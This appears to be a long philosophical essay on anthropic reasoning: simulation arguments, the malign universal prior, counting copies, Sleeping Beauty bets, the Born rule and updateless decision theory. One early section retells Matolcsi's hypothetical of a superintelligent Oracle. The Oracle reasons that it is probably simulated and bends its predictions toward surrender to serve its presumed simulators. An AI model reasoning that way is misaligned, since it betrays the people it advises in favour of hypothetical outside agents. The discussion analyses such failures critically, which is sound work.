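The ordinary simulation argument, which Bostrom made famous, is based on counting observers. If advanced civilisations run a trillion simulations of people in your situation for every such person outside a simulation, and you are equally likely to be any of them, you are almost certainly simulated, wherever the simulations are.

Under the universal prior, the length of a copy's address can matter more than the number of copies. A trillion simulations with 330-bit addresses have about the same total weight as one simulation with a 290-bit address.

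Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, gives a version that relies on the number of copies. It doesn't require a simpler world or a location that takes few bits to specify. A civilisation in a universe with the same laws of physics as yours but a different starting state builds a trillion full-scale replicas of your planet, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. Each replica takes about as many bits to specify as the original, so together they outweigh it by about a trillion to one. The argument also requires that civilisations like yours fairly often go on to build such replicas.

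A commenter under Wyeth's post denies that a trillion simulations have a trillion times the weight of one. This is right if programs pick out a copy by a fixed index, but not if they use coordinates of equal length.

### Does the argument need the universal prior?

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument that the universal prior is malign depends little on the prior itself. He imagines that humanity builds an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe if they make a given decision. Aliens demand territory, and humanity asks the Oracle whether the human president will approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity fights, and asks the same about giving in.

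Humanity would win the war by any normal calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulating only itself and its observations takes little computation, so there may be millions of such simulations for every real crisis. It concludes that it is probably in one, and that whoever runs it wants to influence Oracles elsewhere. It also infers that more civilisations share the aliens' values than humanity's. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of surrender and disapprove of war, because that is what will happen in the simulations.

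In this story, an observer is probably simulated because simulated copies outnumber the others. Matolcsi uses the universal prior only because counting copies doesn't work in an infinite universe. Under that prior, a single simulation can be enough, provided that the simulators' world is simple and the simulation's location in it has a short description. Apart from this, he considers the two arguments, from counting and from the prior, the same. If simple worlds contain no life, or their inhabitants can't control the locations with short descriptions, he relies instead on simulators who live in universes like ours and run more simulations.

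Matolcsi is right that a predictor can go wrong in this way without a universal prior, but his version rests on different assumptions from Xu's. His needs a great many simulations and a rule that gives each of them a substantial share of the probability, while Xu's could work with a single record, if selection saves enough bits. Someone who rejects equal odds among copies can therefore reject Matolcsi's version but would still have to answer Xu's.

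Both versions can give people in the same world different odds of being simulated. In Matolcsi's story, aliens take over a farmer's planet, and the farmer protests that nobody would simulate him in such detail just to fool an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it heard him say.

Another objection is that simulators with opposite aims would cancel out. Xu replies that one simple world may have most of the influence over any given decision. If a hundred groups are equally influential, each could act with 1 percent probability and otherwise leave the decision to the others. Matolcsi says the simulators would all want us to hand power to an AI that works out what the likely simulators want and serves them.

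### Can simulators keep their influence?

The program that reads the record drops out whenever the record differs from what you see. Another reviewer of Xu's post uses Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error to argue that, with enough data, simulators can't keep misleading you in any computable world, because they lose their influence when they make a false prediction. The reviewer adds that this guarantee fails if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its predictions, since the predictor is not computable.

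The bound is also loose. For an ordinary program of 170,330 bits, it allows a total squared error of about 59,000, enough for tens of thousands of completely wrong predictions. A commenter pointed out that simulators may need only one wrong prediction, on an important decision where you never learn whether the prediction was right. A predictor could refuse to answer when its hypotheses disagree, but the commenter thinks this would work only if the ordinary program is at most about 30 bits longer than the simulators' program. Beyond that, the ordinary hypothesis has less than a billionth of the probability of the simulators' hypothesis.

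Dai adds that simulators can stop a simulation some time after interfering and start a fresh one from your latest data. They would then always have simulations that match everything you have seen. Wyeth replies that a program also has to specify when the interference happens. Few moments have short descriptions, so you should expect interference less and less as time passes without it. He admits that this could take many years.

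### The machine, the target and the cost

Simulators also need to know which universal machine you use, since it determines which places have short descriptions. Xu suggests using a very precise detail of history to choose the machine, so that predicting the choice would require a simulation that takes a lot of computation. This would fail against simulators who have enough computing power to run it, or who can coordinate across worlds to cover the possible machines.

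In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist questioned more broadly whether simulators could understand the prior well enough to control its predictions, since they would have less computing power than it takes to use the prior. One reply is that methods for solving the same problem often differ enormously in how much computing power they need.

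Carlsmith makes a related point about simulations that run further simulations. Their makers need enough computing power and a reason to run them, however short the program is. Xu accepts that simulators could use their computers for other things they value. He replies that the amount of computing they would give up is roughly fixed while the number of worlds they might influence is large, and that some worlds may have far more computing power than others. According to Wyeth, a simulators' world must be simple, produce life fairly early, have a lot of computing power, and contain beings who care very much about worlds they can never visit. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

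One could instead use the speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The simulators' world has to run for a very long time, but running a trillion times longer adds only 40 bits, which would barely reduce a 950-bit lead.

A strict time limit would exclude programs that simulate the simulators' world. But a commenter under Wyeth's post notes that any practical limit would also exclude programs that simulate our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The remaining programs would predict your data by approximation. The reviewer who hopes to remove the simulators' advantage doubts that such limits are enough, because a capable predictor could reason about what simulators would probably do without running their world.

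## When it is unclear how many copies there are

To use SIA or SSA, you need to know how many copies of you each world contains, and sometimes that number is unclear. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind together with the virtual world it lives in. An engineer divides the computer in two, treating every wire the same way:

1. At first, current flows along an ordinary wire.
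2. The engineer imagines a plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. The engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
4. The engineer cuts through the insulation, moves the halves far apart, and adjusts the power supply so that each half carries the same current as the original wire.

Once the engineer has done the same to the memory and the logic gates, two computers are running the same program in sync. If there was one mind at the start and there are two at the end, Bostrom thinks the second appeared at the third step, because imagining a plane does nothing to the wire and the last step only separates two systems that already work independently. Before the third step, current blocked in the top half of a wire would have flowed around through the bottom half. After it, each half would go on computing by itself if somebody changed its inputs.

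### One experience or two

Bostrom's answer assumes Duplication, the view that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences. The opposite view, Unification, is that they share a single experience. (He treats the number of persons as a separate question.)

His first argument for Duplication is ethical. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain. If the universe is also infinite and chance produces every possible brain state somewhere, every possible pain already exists, so nobody can ever cause any more.

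His second argument is that Unification would stop our observations from counting as evidence in a large universe. In such a universe, our reading of the background radiation is evidence only because correct readings are more common than mistaken ones. Under Unification, each exact experience occurs once however many brains have it, so mistaken readings would be just as common. Neal's method has the same problem in an infinite universe.

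On the everything-list, a contributor signing as Bruno called the ethical argument wishful thinking. This objection would be good if Duplication were purely a claim about physics, but Bostrom suggests that its consequences for ethics and evidence are part of what it means.

### Fractions of a mind

The engineer could also insulate one component at a time in the third step. The second experience would then begin in parts, with each insulated section duplicating whatever experience it would produce on its own. A single logic gate would produce none.

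Alternatively, the engineer could insulate the whole computer at once with a sheet that slowly gets thicker. Bostrom models a thin sheet as a random device that lets each signal through with probability *P*. When *P* is 1 there is one computer, and when *P* is 0 there are two. For values in between, he thinks the whole experience may be duplicated to some degree.

The same problem arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99 percent of the time, and on one lucky run they all do. As the gates become less reliable, a lucky run eventually amounts to noise that happens to match the program. Bostrom finds it implausible that the experience disappears at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that a computer could produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85.

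A mind with a fractional quantity of experience would notice nothing unusual. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, it hurts exactly as before, but there is less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has it instead of two. Someone could object that it is indeterminate whether the computer runs the mind's program. Bostrom replies that fractional numbers would then be a way to make our concept of a mind more precise.

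SIA could use fractional counts, giving a world with 1.5 copies of you 1.5 times the weight of a world with one. But SIA takes the count as an input, and Bostrom gives no formula for calculating it.

### A computer two atoms thick

Christiano thinks the universal prior makes it unnecessary to count minds. He imagines a simulation of you on a computer two atoms thick. Someone can split it into two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation. If splitting it changed the total prior weight, the change would have to happen at some point, and he sees no good candidate. The two layers might already have been able to run independently before the split. After it, the two computers might keep comparing their states and destroy themselves if they ever differed, and it would be strange if these checks merged two minds into one.

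He argues that the split doesn't change the total weight under the universal prior. Suppose each layer's locator takes 330 bits. Together, the two locators have weight 2 × 2^(−330) = 2^(−329). After the split, there is still one locator for each layer, so the total is the same. Bostrom's four steps don't change the total either.

The drawback is that thicker hardware gets more weight. If one computer has wires 1,024 atoms thick, another has wires one atom thick, and both simulate you, the odds are 1,024 to 1 that you are on the thick one. By the same reasoning, slower hardware also gets more weight. A computer that takes two seconds to produce a given moment of your experience gets twice the weight of one that takes one second.

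One reader objected that two nearly identical descriptions should count for less than two very different ones. The universal prior makes no such distinction.

Dai asked Christiano to imagine living on the computer whose wires are two atoms thick. Its keeper lets him choose between moving to a computer with wires one atom thick and a coin toss that shuts the simulation down if it lands heads. Moving halves his weight for certain, and the coin toss halves it on average, so someone who goes by weight alone should be indifferent. Almost anybody would rather move, since they would feel no difference afterwards. If the wires were 1,024 atoms thick, someone who goes by weight alone would consider moving to the thinnest computer as bad as a 99.9 percent chance of being shut down. Dai suggested that how much we care about a moment need not match its weight exactly.

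### Atoms, computers or histories

Carlsmith asks why the shortest locator should select atoms. It might instead select from a list of computers or causal structures, and then thickness wouldn't matter. He also thinks Christiano is too worried about vagueness. Philosophers already tolerate vague boundaries in many things that matter, and anyone who thinks minds are computations may have to accept some vagueness anyway, because it is often unclear which computation a physical object is running.

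Locators that select computers bring back the counting problem, because they need a rule for when one computer becomes two. But the universal prior includes many programs with different rules. Suppose the insulation in Bostrom's computer is half finished, and programs with 30 percent of the weight already count two computers while the rest count one. If the list of computers is long, the extra entry barely changes the length of the index, so the total weight is about 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 times its original value. As the insulation thickens, the total rises gradually from 1 to 2 times that value. This resembles Bostrom's fractional minds, except that the fractions come from the choice of universal machine.

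One commenter on Christiano's post proposed a tracking locator, which starts from an early version of the computer and follows it. This locator needs an extra bit when the computer splits, but almost no change when the computer only loses a layer.

| State of the computer | Weight with coordinates | Weight with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 2^(−329) | 2^(−400) |
| After losing a layer | 2^(−330) | 2^(−400) |
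| After splitting, each half | 2^(−330) | 2^(−401) |
| After splitting, both halves together | 2^(−329) | 2^(−400) |

Both kinds of locator keep the total the same when the computer splits, but only coordinates lose weight when it gets thinner.

The difference affects what you should believe. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an engineer alters your two-layer computer, and you notice nothing either way. The next table gives the probability that the engineer altered it. The table uses Bostrom's way of counting minds for SIA.

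| What the engineer may have done | SIA | Coordinates | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a layer | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Split the computer into two thin ones | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copied you onto a second two-layer computer | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The tracking column assumes that the locator treats both copies as continuing your history.

Tracking doesn't completely remove the advantage of thick hardware, because the locator still has to find a starting point, and a computer that was thick at the start is easier to find. Describing the tracking rule also takes extra bits. A single observer-moment can be located without that rule, so programs that use coordinates have most of the weight, and thinning the computer roughly halves the total. A record of a whole life needs a tracking rule anyway, so losing a layer partway through should make almost no difference to its weight. The answer to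 Dai's puzzle therefore depends partly on whether the universal prior applies to moments, as in UDASSA, or to continuing streams of data.

### The Anthropic Trilemma

If copying changes what you should expect, you might be able to exploit it. In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009), you are a computer program with a ticket in a lottery, and the odds are a billion to one against you. A quantum event decides the lottery, so on the many-worlds interpretation some branch of the universe contains a winner. You suspend yourself before the draw. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds to see the result, then merges them back into one. If you lose, you wake up as usual.

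To merge two copies, the computer compares them bit by bit. It keeps each bit that matches and deletes the whole program if any bit differs, so the merged program depends equally on both copies.

If every copy counts equally, the winners have a weight of 10^12 × 10^(−9) = 1,000, against about 1 for the loser. Five seconds after waking, you should therefore be 99.9 percent sure of seeing that you have won. Yudkowsky considers three responses and dislikes them all:

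- You could accept that the trick works, and that people can steer their own futures in a way that nobody else can detect.
- You could expect to have won after five seconds but to have lost after fifteen, when the copies have merged. Bostrom gave this answer when Yudkowsky put the problem to him.
- You could deny that any future person is you in a sense that matters for what you should expect. Yudkowsky doubts that even a selfish person who believed this could calmly jump off a cliff.

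Bostrom's answer breaks an ordinary rule of probability. If you have won after five seconds, you will almost certainly still have won after fifteen, and if you have lost, you will still have lost. So if your chance of having won is 99.9 percent after five seconds, it should still be 99.9 percent after fifteen, but Bostrom's answer makes it one in a billion.

Yudkowsky also considers Unification, the view that a trillion identical copies count as one. He thinks it changes little, because the copies could each see a slightly different scene, forget the detail and then merge. One commenter suggested avoiding exact copies by waking the winner three times and the loser once, and erasing the winner's memory after each waking. This turns the lottery into a version of Sleeping Beauty.

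The answer with locators depends on what they track and what happens to the hardware. Assume the winning branch starts with a billionth of the total weight.

| How the locator works | Chance of having won after 5 seconds | Chance of having won after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, and the merged program keeps all the hardware | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Coordinates, and the extra hardware shuts down | 99.9% | One in a billion |
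| Tracking | One in a billion | One in a billion |

In the first row, merging stacks a trillion thin computers into a thick one that keeps their combined weight, so the trick works. The second row gives Bostrom's answer. This breaks no rule of UDASSA, because UDASSA doesn't connect the two moments, but it is close to the third response.

Tracking avoids the trick because a locator needs about 40 extra bits to follow one of a trillion copies, so the copies together have the same weight as the single winner they were copied from. When they merge, all trillion routes lead to the same program, and their weights add up to the original amount. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed much the same rule without mentioning programs. Copies that branch off from a person divide that person's weight, while people with no such connection add new weight.

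I think tracking gives the most natural result here, but that doesn't show that tracking locators are the shortest. Tracking also has the drawback of making the odds among copies depend on the order in which the machine made them, as in Dai's example.

### Quantum branching

Yudkowsky points out that quantum mechanics already behaves like the last row of the table. Each possible outcome has a number called an amplitude, and the Born rule gives the outcome's probability as the square of the amplitude's size. When a branch splits, the squares for the new branches add up to the square for the old one, so making the winning branch split a trillion times would leave the chance of winning at one in a billion.

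On the many-worlds interpretation, every outcome happens, so it isn't obvious why some should be more probable than others. Christiano argues that a program for your observations has to include a rule for selecting a branch, and that the Born rule takes little code to specify. His program computes the quantum state of the universe and uses random input bits to draw one classical configuration, a definite arrangement of everything, with probability proportional to its squared amplitude.

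A rival program could use the size of the amplitude without squaring it. Suppose an experiment has two outcomes with Born probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. Without squaring, the odds are √0.9 to √0.1, or 3 to 1, so the probabilities are 75 and 25 percent. If you repeat the experiment 1,000 times and see the first outcome 900 times, your data favor the Born rule by about 10^31 to 1, enough to outweigh a 100-bit advantage for the rival program.

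The rival rule is probably also more complicated. The laws of quantum mechanics keep the sum of the squares constant, so a program has to scale it to 1 only once. The sum of the unsquared sizes changes whenever a branch splits. If a branch with amplitude 1 splits into two equal branches, each has amplitude 1/√2, and their sizes add up to 1.41. The program would have to rescale the total at every moment, and Christiano adds that in an infinite universe the total would be infinite. The unsquared rule would also bring back the lottery trick, because splitting the winning branch into a trillion equal branches would multiply its total size by a million and raise the chance of winning to about 97 percent.

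A program could also switch from one rule to the other at a particular experiment, but it would need extra bits to specify the switch. This is the usual reason to expect the laws of physics to stay the same.

Several readers thought this fell short of an explanation. One objected that Christiano had only shown that the Born rule is simple and fits the data. Christiano answered that Occam's razor supports the rest of physics in the same way. The reader replied that a real explanation would derive the rule from something simpler. Another reader noted that Christiano calls our having the Born rule no more or less mysterious than our having the laws of physics we do, and concluded that he hadn't derived it. The program also has to specify the classical configurations, because a quantum state doesn't have to be described as a combination of them.

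### A derivation from self-locating uncertainty

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, do try to derive the rule. ("Everettian" refers to the many-worlds interpretation.) They start from the period after a measurement has split the universe but before the experimenter knows the result. Every experimenter passes through this period, because the split takes less than 10^(−20) seconds and a thought takes tens of milliseconds. During it, she can ask which branch she is in.

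Even here it is unclear how many copies there are. Until Alice, the experimenter, learns the result, her state is the same in both branches, and the equations are equally consistent with one Alice or two. Sebens and Carroll choose to count two, which allows her to wonder which one she is.

Elga's principle would then seem to give every branch equal odds. Sebens and Carroll test this with two particles. Alice's device measures the first, which has an even chance of being up or down. If it is up, Bob's device measures the second particle, which splits that branch in two. Alice hasn't looked at anything yet. If she counts branches, she should give "down" a probability of 1/2 before Bob's measurement and 1/3 after it, although nothing has happened to her, her particle or her device. The Born rule gives 1/2 both times. Realistic cases often have no definite number of branches to count.

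Sebens and Carroll replace Elga's principle with the Epistemic Separability Principle. Under this principle, your odds of being each of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on what happens elsewhere, as long as there are no further copies of you there.

To illustrate the principle, suppose the universe has split into two branches of equal amplitude. One detector shows a heart in branch 1 and a diamond in branch 2. A second detector shows a club in branch 1 and a spade in branch 2. Compare this with a case where the second detector is wired the other way round, so that it shows a spade in branch 1 and a club in branch 2.

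- The second detector is irrelevant to whether you are in the branch with the heart, so the heart has the same probability in both cases.
- The first detector is irrelevant to whether you are in the branch with the spade, so the spade has the same probability in both cases.
- In the rewired case, the heart and the spade are in the same branch, so they have the same probability.

The heart and the spade must therefore be equally likely in the original case too. They are in different branches there, so each branch has probability 1/2.

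Similar reasoning applies to unequal amplitudes. Suppose two branches have squared amplitudes of 1/3 and 2/3, and a distant event splits the larger one into two branches of 1/3 each. The three branches are now equally likely. By the principle, the distant event can't have changed your odds, so the larger branch had a probability of 2/3 before the split.

This derives the Born rule only for someone who accepts the principle and the decision to count two Alices. Christiano's argument shows that the universal prior can accommodate the rule with few extra bits, but it relies on past observations to select the rule rather than deriving it.

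The two approaches are also hard to combine. On Carlsmith's machine, repainting the numbers on two doors can change the odds between the people behind them. Sebens and Carroll's principle forbids this if the numbers are on the outside of the doors. They also show that a stronger version of their principle gives ordinary copies equal odds, as Elga's principle does. Anyone who uses locator length to set the odds among copies must therefore give up some of those odds to use Sebens and Carroll's derivation.

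## Betting and choosing as one of many copies

Carlsmith tests unequal odds with a bet. God wakes you twice, once in room 1 and once in room 2, and erases your memory in between. On Carlsmith's three-symbol machine the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of room 1, so each waking should be 75 percent confident of being there. Somebody then offers each waking a deal that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2. The expected gain is

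0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5,

so each waking accepts. One gains $30 and the other loses $70. Together they lose $40, and they lose it again every time God repeats the experiment.

At even odds, each waking would expect to lose $20 and would refuse. That is half of their joint loss, because when the copies in a world have equal odds, each copy's expected gain equals the group's average gain. A deal then looks good to each copy exactly when it is good for the group. With any other odds, a deal can look good to each copy but be bad for the group, or the reverse. If room 1 is three times as likely as room 2, both wakings accept any deal whose cost in room 2 is less than three times its payment in room 1, but the group loses whenever the cost is larger than the payment.

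Copies who pool their money should therefore bet at even odds. But Carlsmith stipulates that each waking cares only about herself, and the bet doesn't show that such a person is making a mistake. Steiner's player in the chocolate game could only lose, whereas here the waking in room 1 gains $30.

Repeating the bet doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a machine copies you instead of waking you twice, each copy takes the deal, and all the copies go through it again, for ten rounds. Of the 1,024 people at the end, 56 are ahead, 120 have broken even and 848 have lost money. That looks like strong evidence against the 3-to-1 odds. By those odds, however, the 56 winners have 53 percent of the total weight, so somebody who trusts the odds still expects to finish ahead. The head count persuades only people who already think that each successor should count equally. (Solomonoff induction would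 not keep recommending the deal, because patternless records of past rooms push its odds towards even.)

### Choosing a policy without odds

If the copies' goal determines their best betting odds, as Adlam points out, it may make sense to start from the goal and leave out the odds. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives a method for this. You take the probability of each world as an outsider would judge it and specify how much the copies value one another's gains. Identical copies in the same situation will choose alike, so you then compare the policies they might all follow and pick the one with the highest expected value.

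In his example, researchers offer Sleeping Beauty a coupon each time she wakes. It pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide the highest price *x* she would pay. If the coin landed heads, she buys one coupon and loses *x*, and if it landed tails, she buys two and gains 1 − *x* on each.

If she values the total, the policy of buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she values the average gain per waking, it is worth

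½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and she should stop at £1/2. A thirder who considered only her own coupon would pay up to £2/3, and a halfer up to £1/2. Beauty reaches the same prices without ever asking how likely it is that the coin landed tails, given that she is awake.

Averaging also reproduces the reference class problem, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of whose welfare to average. Suppose Beauty averages over everyone she cares about, including *N* bystanders who exist however the coin lands. Her highest price becomes (2*N* + 2)/(3*N* + 4), which rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 as *N* grows. This equals SSA's probability for tails when the reference class includes the same bystanders.

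Selfish copies are harder to handle. Armstrong supposes that heads produces either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails produces both. The two are identical apart from their names, and neither knows which she is. The table shows what buying is worth to Sleeping Beauty.

| What she values | Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
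|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | −*x* | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | £2/3 |
| Average gain | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Her own gain, defined by her body | −*x* | 0 | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |
| Her own gain, defined by her psychology | −*x* | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |

Under the bodily definition, Beauty cares about nobody in a world that contains only Snow White, while under the psychological definition, whoever exists on heads counts as Beauty. Armstrong suspects that selfishness is not a stable idea, since people who could change their definition of it would have reasons to.

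The Presumptuous Philosopher's bets also depend on what he values. Suppose the larger universe contains a trillion philosophers for each one in the smaller. A philosopher who values everybody's winnings will bet on the larger universe at a trillion to one, because if he is right, a trillion philosophers win. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other gamble with a small chance of an enormous benefit. Armstrong also says that a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, but according to his table, that holds only for psychological selfishness. A philosopher who identifies with his body will bet like one who values everybody's winnings.

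### What the method assumes

Armstrong defends these answers by imagining Beauty on Sunday, when she could commit her later selves to a policy. For copies who never had such a chance to commit, he adds the principle that the history of a problem shouldn't affect the choice if the options, chances and outcomes are the same. For selfish copies, he also assumes that a copy should choose the same way in two situations if the copies' possible joint decisions and the resulting payoffs are the same in both.

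Someone who counts only the effects her own act causes may object that buying a coupon on Monday doesn't cause a purchase on Tuesday. Armstrong replies that even she would want her future copies to follow the joint policy. He also points out that some beliefs about joint action make themselves true. If two identical copies both believe they will choose alike, they will be right, whereas if both believe they will choose differently, they will be wrong because they will still choose alike. Under his theory, people should adopt self-confirming beliefs with anyone who will do the same. The theory is incomplete for people who are not identical, because they may have to bargain over how to divide the gains.

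A copy's bets alone don't reveal her odds, because a change in what she takes responsibility for can cancel a change in her probabilities. A thirder who takes responsibility for one coupon will pay up to £2/3 for it, and so will a halfer who takes responsibility for both coupons that she and her copy buy on tails.

But a copy must not make both adjustments, because that counts the second copy twice. Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* gives an example in which a coin lands heads with probability *Q*. Heads produces one copy and tails produces two, and each copy gains one unit of welfare for guessing the result correctly. If the copies value total welfare, guessing heads has an expected value of *Q* and guessing tails has an expected value of 2(1 − *Q*), so they should guess heads when *Q* is above 2/3. A copy who uses SIA and also counts both copies' gains won't guess heads until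 *Q* exceeds 4/5. If *Q* is 3/4, she guesses tails for an expected 0.5 units, when heads would have brought 0.75.

### Why Dai gave up UDASSA

Dai has written that he gave up UDASSA in favour of updateless decision theory, or UDT. In UDT, you choose a policy, which specifies what you would do after each possible set of observations. You choose the one that looks best under the prior, before you have observed anything, and then carry it out. Armstrong describes his theory as the version of UDT for problems about copies.

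UDASSA assigns a weight to each observer-moment, but those weights don't determine what to do. Suppose a coin has a 60 percent chance of heads. Heads produces one copy and tails produces two, with locators of equal length. Every copy guesses how the coin landed, and if the guess is right, a charity receives a single payment of £100. The weights are 0.6 for heads and 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for tails, so each copy should be about 57 percent confident of tails. If the copies therefore guess tails, the charity gets the money only 40 percent of the time, whereas it would get the money 60 percent of the time if they guessed heads.

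If the charity instead received £100 for each correct guess, guessing tails would be better, by £80 to £60. The weights are the same in both versions, and only the effect of the policy differs. A UDASSA user can get the right answer to the first version by crediting each of the two copies with half of the payment, but she is then reasoning about the joint policy. *UDASSA* cites a message on Dai's mailing list as another possible case where UDT seems to give the intuitive answer and UDASSA does not.

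UDT also avoids the question of which future moment to expect. Dai had complained that UDASSA didn't determine whether you will remain the original after a machine copies you and then copies the copy. UDT only requires you to have preferences about a policy's consequences for all three people. This moves the problem into your preferences, since somebody who cares specially about her own future must still decide which of the three people count as her.

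### Weights as degrees of concern

UDT still needs weights for the possible worlds. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers four things that such weights could mean:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
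- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each.

Dai finds all four arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance, yet the choice of universal machine already builds information into a universal prior, and it is unclear where that information came from. Dai argues that even if evolution built a sensible prior into our genes, it could at best have improved on some earlier prior, which would raise the same question.

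He leans towards the last reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. But this reading adds another hard problem to those people already label "values", where it may never be solved. The forum post *PSA* treats this reading and the idea of an objective simplicity prior as the two main sides of a debate that has lasted two decades.

Dai later extended the idea from worlds to observer-moments, so that the universal prior would measure how much you care about each one. If a policy gives copy *i* in some world a gain of *g*_i, its value is

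the sum over all worlds and copies of 2^(−(*w* + *l*_i)) × *g*_i.

Someone who reads the weights as probabilities and counts only her own gain uses the same sum, apart from rescaling, so both people accept Carlsmith's deal in rooms 1 and 2. One accepts because she thinks she is probably in room 1. The other has no such belief, but she cares three times as much about the waking in room 1 as about the one in room 2, so for her a $30 gain in room 1 outweighs a $70 loss in room 2.

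### Is it arbitrary to care less about a long address?

Carlsmith finds it hard to defend caring more about people with short locators. The people in the rooms are equally real and suffer equally, so he compares it to caring more about people with blond hair or green hats. In his example, you give Joe 1 a lollipop instead of saving Joe 100's arm. On his machine, Joe 100's room number has six more digits, so Joe 1 would matter 3^6 = 729 times as much. He also asks how you would feel about this policy if you turned out to be Joe 100.

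Tomasik calls the view repugnant because he thinks the same computation should count equally however hard it is to find. He notes that Christiano concedes such worries are more serious when the universal prior is used to allocate moral value than when it is used to make predictions. But Christiano adds that anyone who rejects the prior for allocating moral value should also reject it for making predictions.

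Nobody is forced to have these preferences, but that is a weak defence, since nobody is forced to prefer green hats either. A commenter on Dai's post raised the same worry about worlds, asking why he shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes his way if no fact makes one world more real than another. One reply was that he probably wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets even if convinced that every possible world is real, so he must already care more about simple worlds. That test is reasonable, but it counts against caring about copies according to locator length, because hardly anyone would favour Joe 1 over Joe 100, even though most people plan as though the world is simple.

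I think the best reply comes from infinite populations. Suppose there is an endless row of Joes in pain, and you can relieve either every second Joe or every third. If you care about every Joe equally, both options do an infinite amount of good, so you can't rank them by their totals. You can compare them if your concern for all the Joes adds up to a finite amount, but then it must fall off somewhere along the row. Anyone who insists on caring equally needs another way to choose, such as comparing the density of relieved Joes.

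As with the odds, this justifies some inequality, but not a factor of 729 between rooms 1 and 100. Dai's reading allows a gentler decline, because he sees no reason why a measure of concern must be as simple as possible. But anyone who chooses a gentler decline is correcting the universal prior with moral judgments that don't come from it.

### What a second identical copy is worth

All these calculations assume that gains to different copies can be added or averaged. Dai questions this in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He considers copies of a mind that don't affect one another but stay identical because they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. In his example, Omega tells you that you live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. You must choose between keeping one copy for certain and taking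 a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100.

If each copy adds the same value, the options are equally good, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. The universal prior gives the same result if the copies' locators have equal lengths. Yet most of us would surely keep the one copy. Dai took this clear preference as a sign that we value extra copies of the same mind less, though he expected much more disagreement about copies that are only similar.

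One commenter thought that ordinary risk aversion could explain the preference. Another replied that people avoid risks with money because their hundredth dollar is worth less to them than their first. Applying that explanation to copies requires assuming that the hundredth copy is worth less than the first, which is the claim in dispute.

Discounting copies also changes betting odds. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) offers Sleeping Beauty a choice each time she wakes. She can have a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a piece with probability *p*, decided by a fresh run of a random number generator. Her "probability" of heads is the value of *p* at which she is indifferent between the two.

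If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it both times is twice as good as eating it once, *p* is 1/3. If the second time adds nothing, only the chance of eating it at least once matters. Betting on heads gives a chance of 1/2. The generator gives a chance of *p* on heads and 1 − (1 − *p*)² on tails. She is therefore indifferent when

½*p* + ½(1 − (1 − *p*)²) = ½,

which makes *p* about 0.382. If a single run of the generator decided both wakings, the same values would make *p* equal to 1/2.

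Matolcsi concludes that for questions about copies and simulations, it is better to ask which bet or action is at stake than to ask for a probability. (If he has to choose, he considers SIA generally closer to the truth than SSA.) The example supports him at least in that a person can know everything about the coin and the wakings and still have no single betting rate until she decides what a repeated experience is worth.

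### Being all your copies at once

Tomasik goes further and drops the question of which copy you are. In a February 2015 update, he rejects much of his earlier reasoning, which had divided probability among indistinguishable observers. He thinks that when several computers run the same mind, "you", as someone who makes choices, are the program they all run. Whatever you decide happens on every computer, so you should add up the consequences everywhere. In Carlsmith's rooms, you are both wakings, so the deal costs you $40 and you refuse it.

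The same idea leads to a practical answer to the problem of Boltzmann brains. Suppose you have measured the background radiation at 2.7 degrees. You are both the copies who made that reading correctly and the copies who formed by chance, but the chance copies will vanish almost at once whatever you decide. You should therefore act as though the reading is right, because that helps the copies whose actions have lasting effects. This argument gives you no reason to believe the reading, but it justifies acting on it however many Boltzmann brains there are, as long as their brief experiences don't depend much on your choice.

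Tomasik's view works least well when copies are about to diverge. Dr. Evil and his duplicate may be one program while they read the message, but only the duplicate faces torture. A selfish Dr. Evil who accepts that he is both men still has to decide how much each man's future matters to him.

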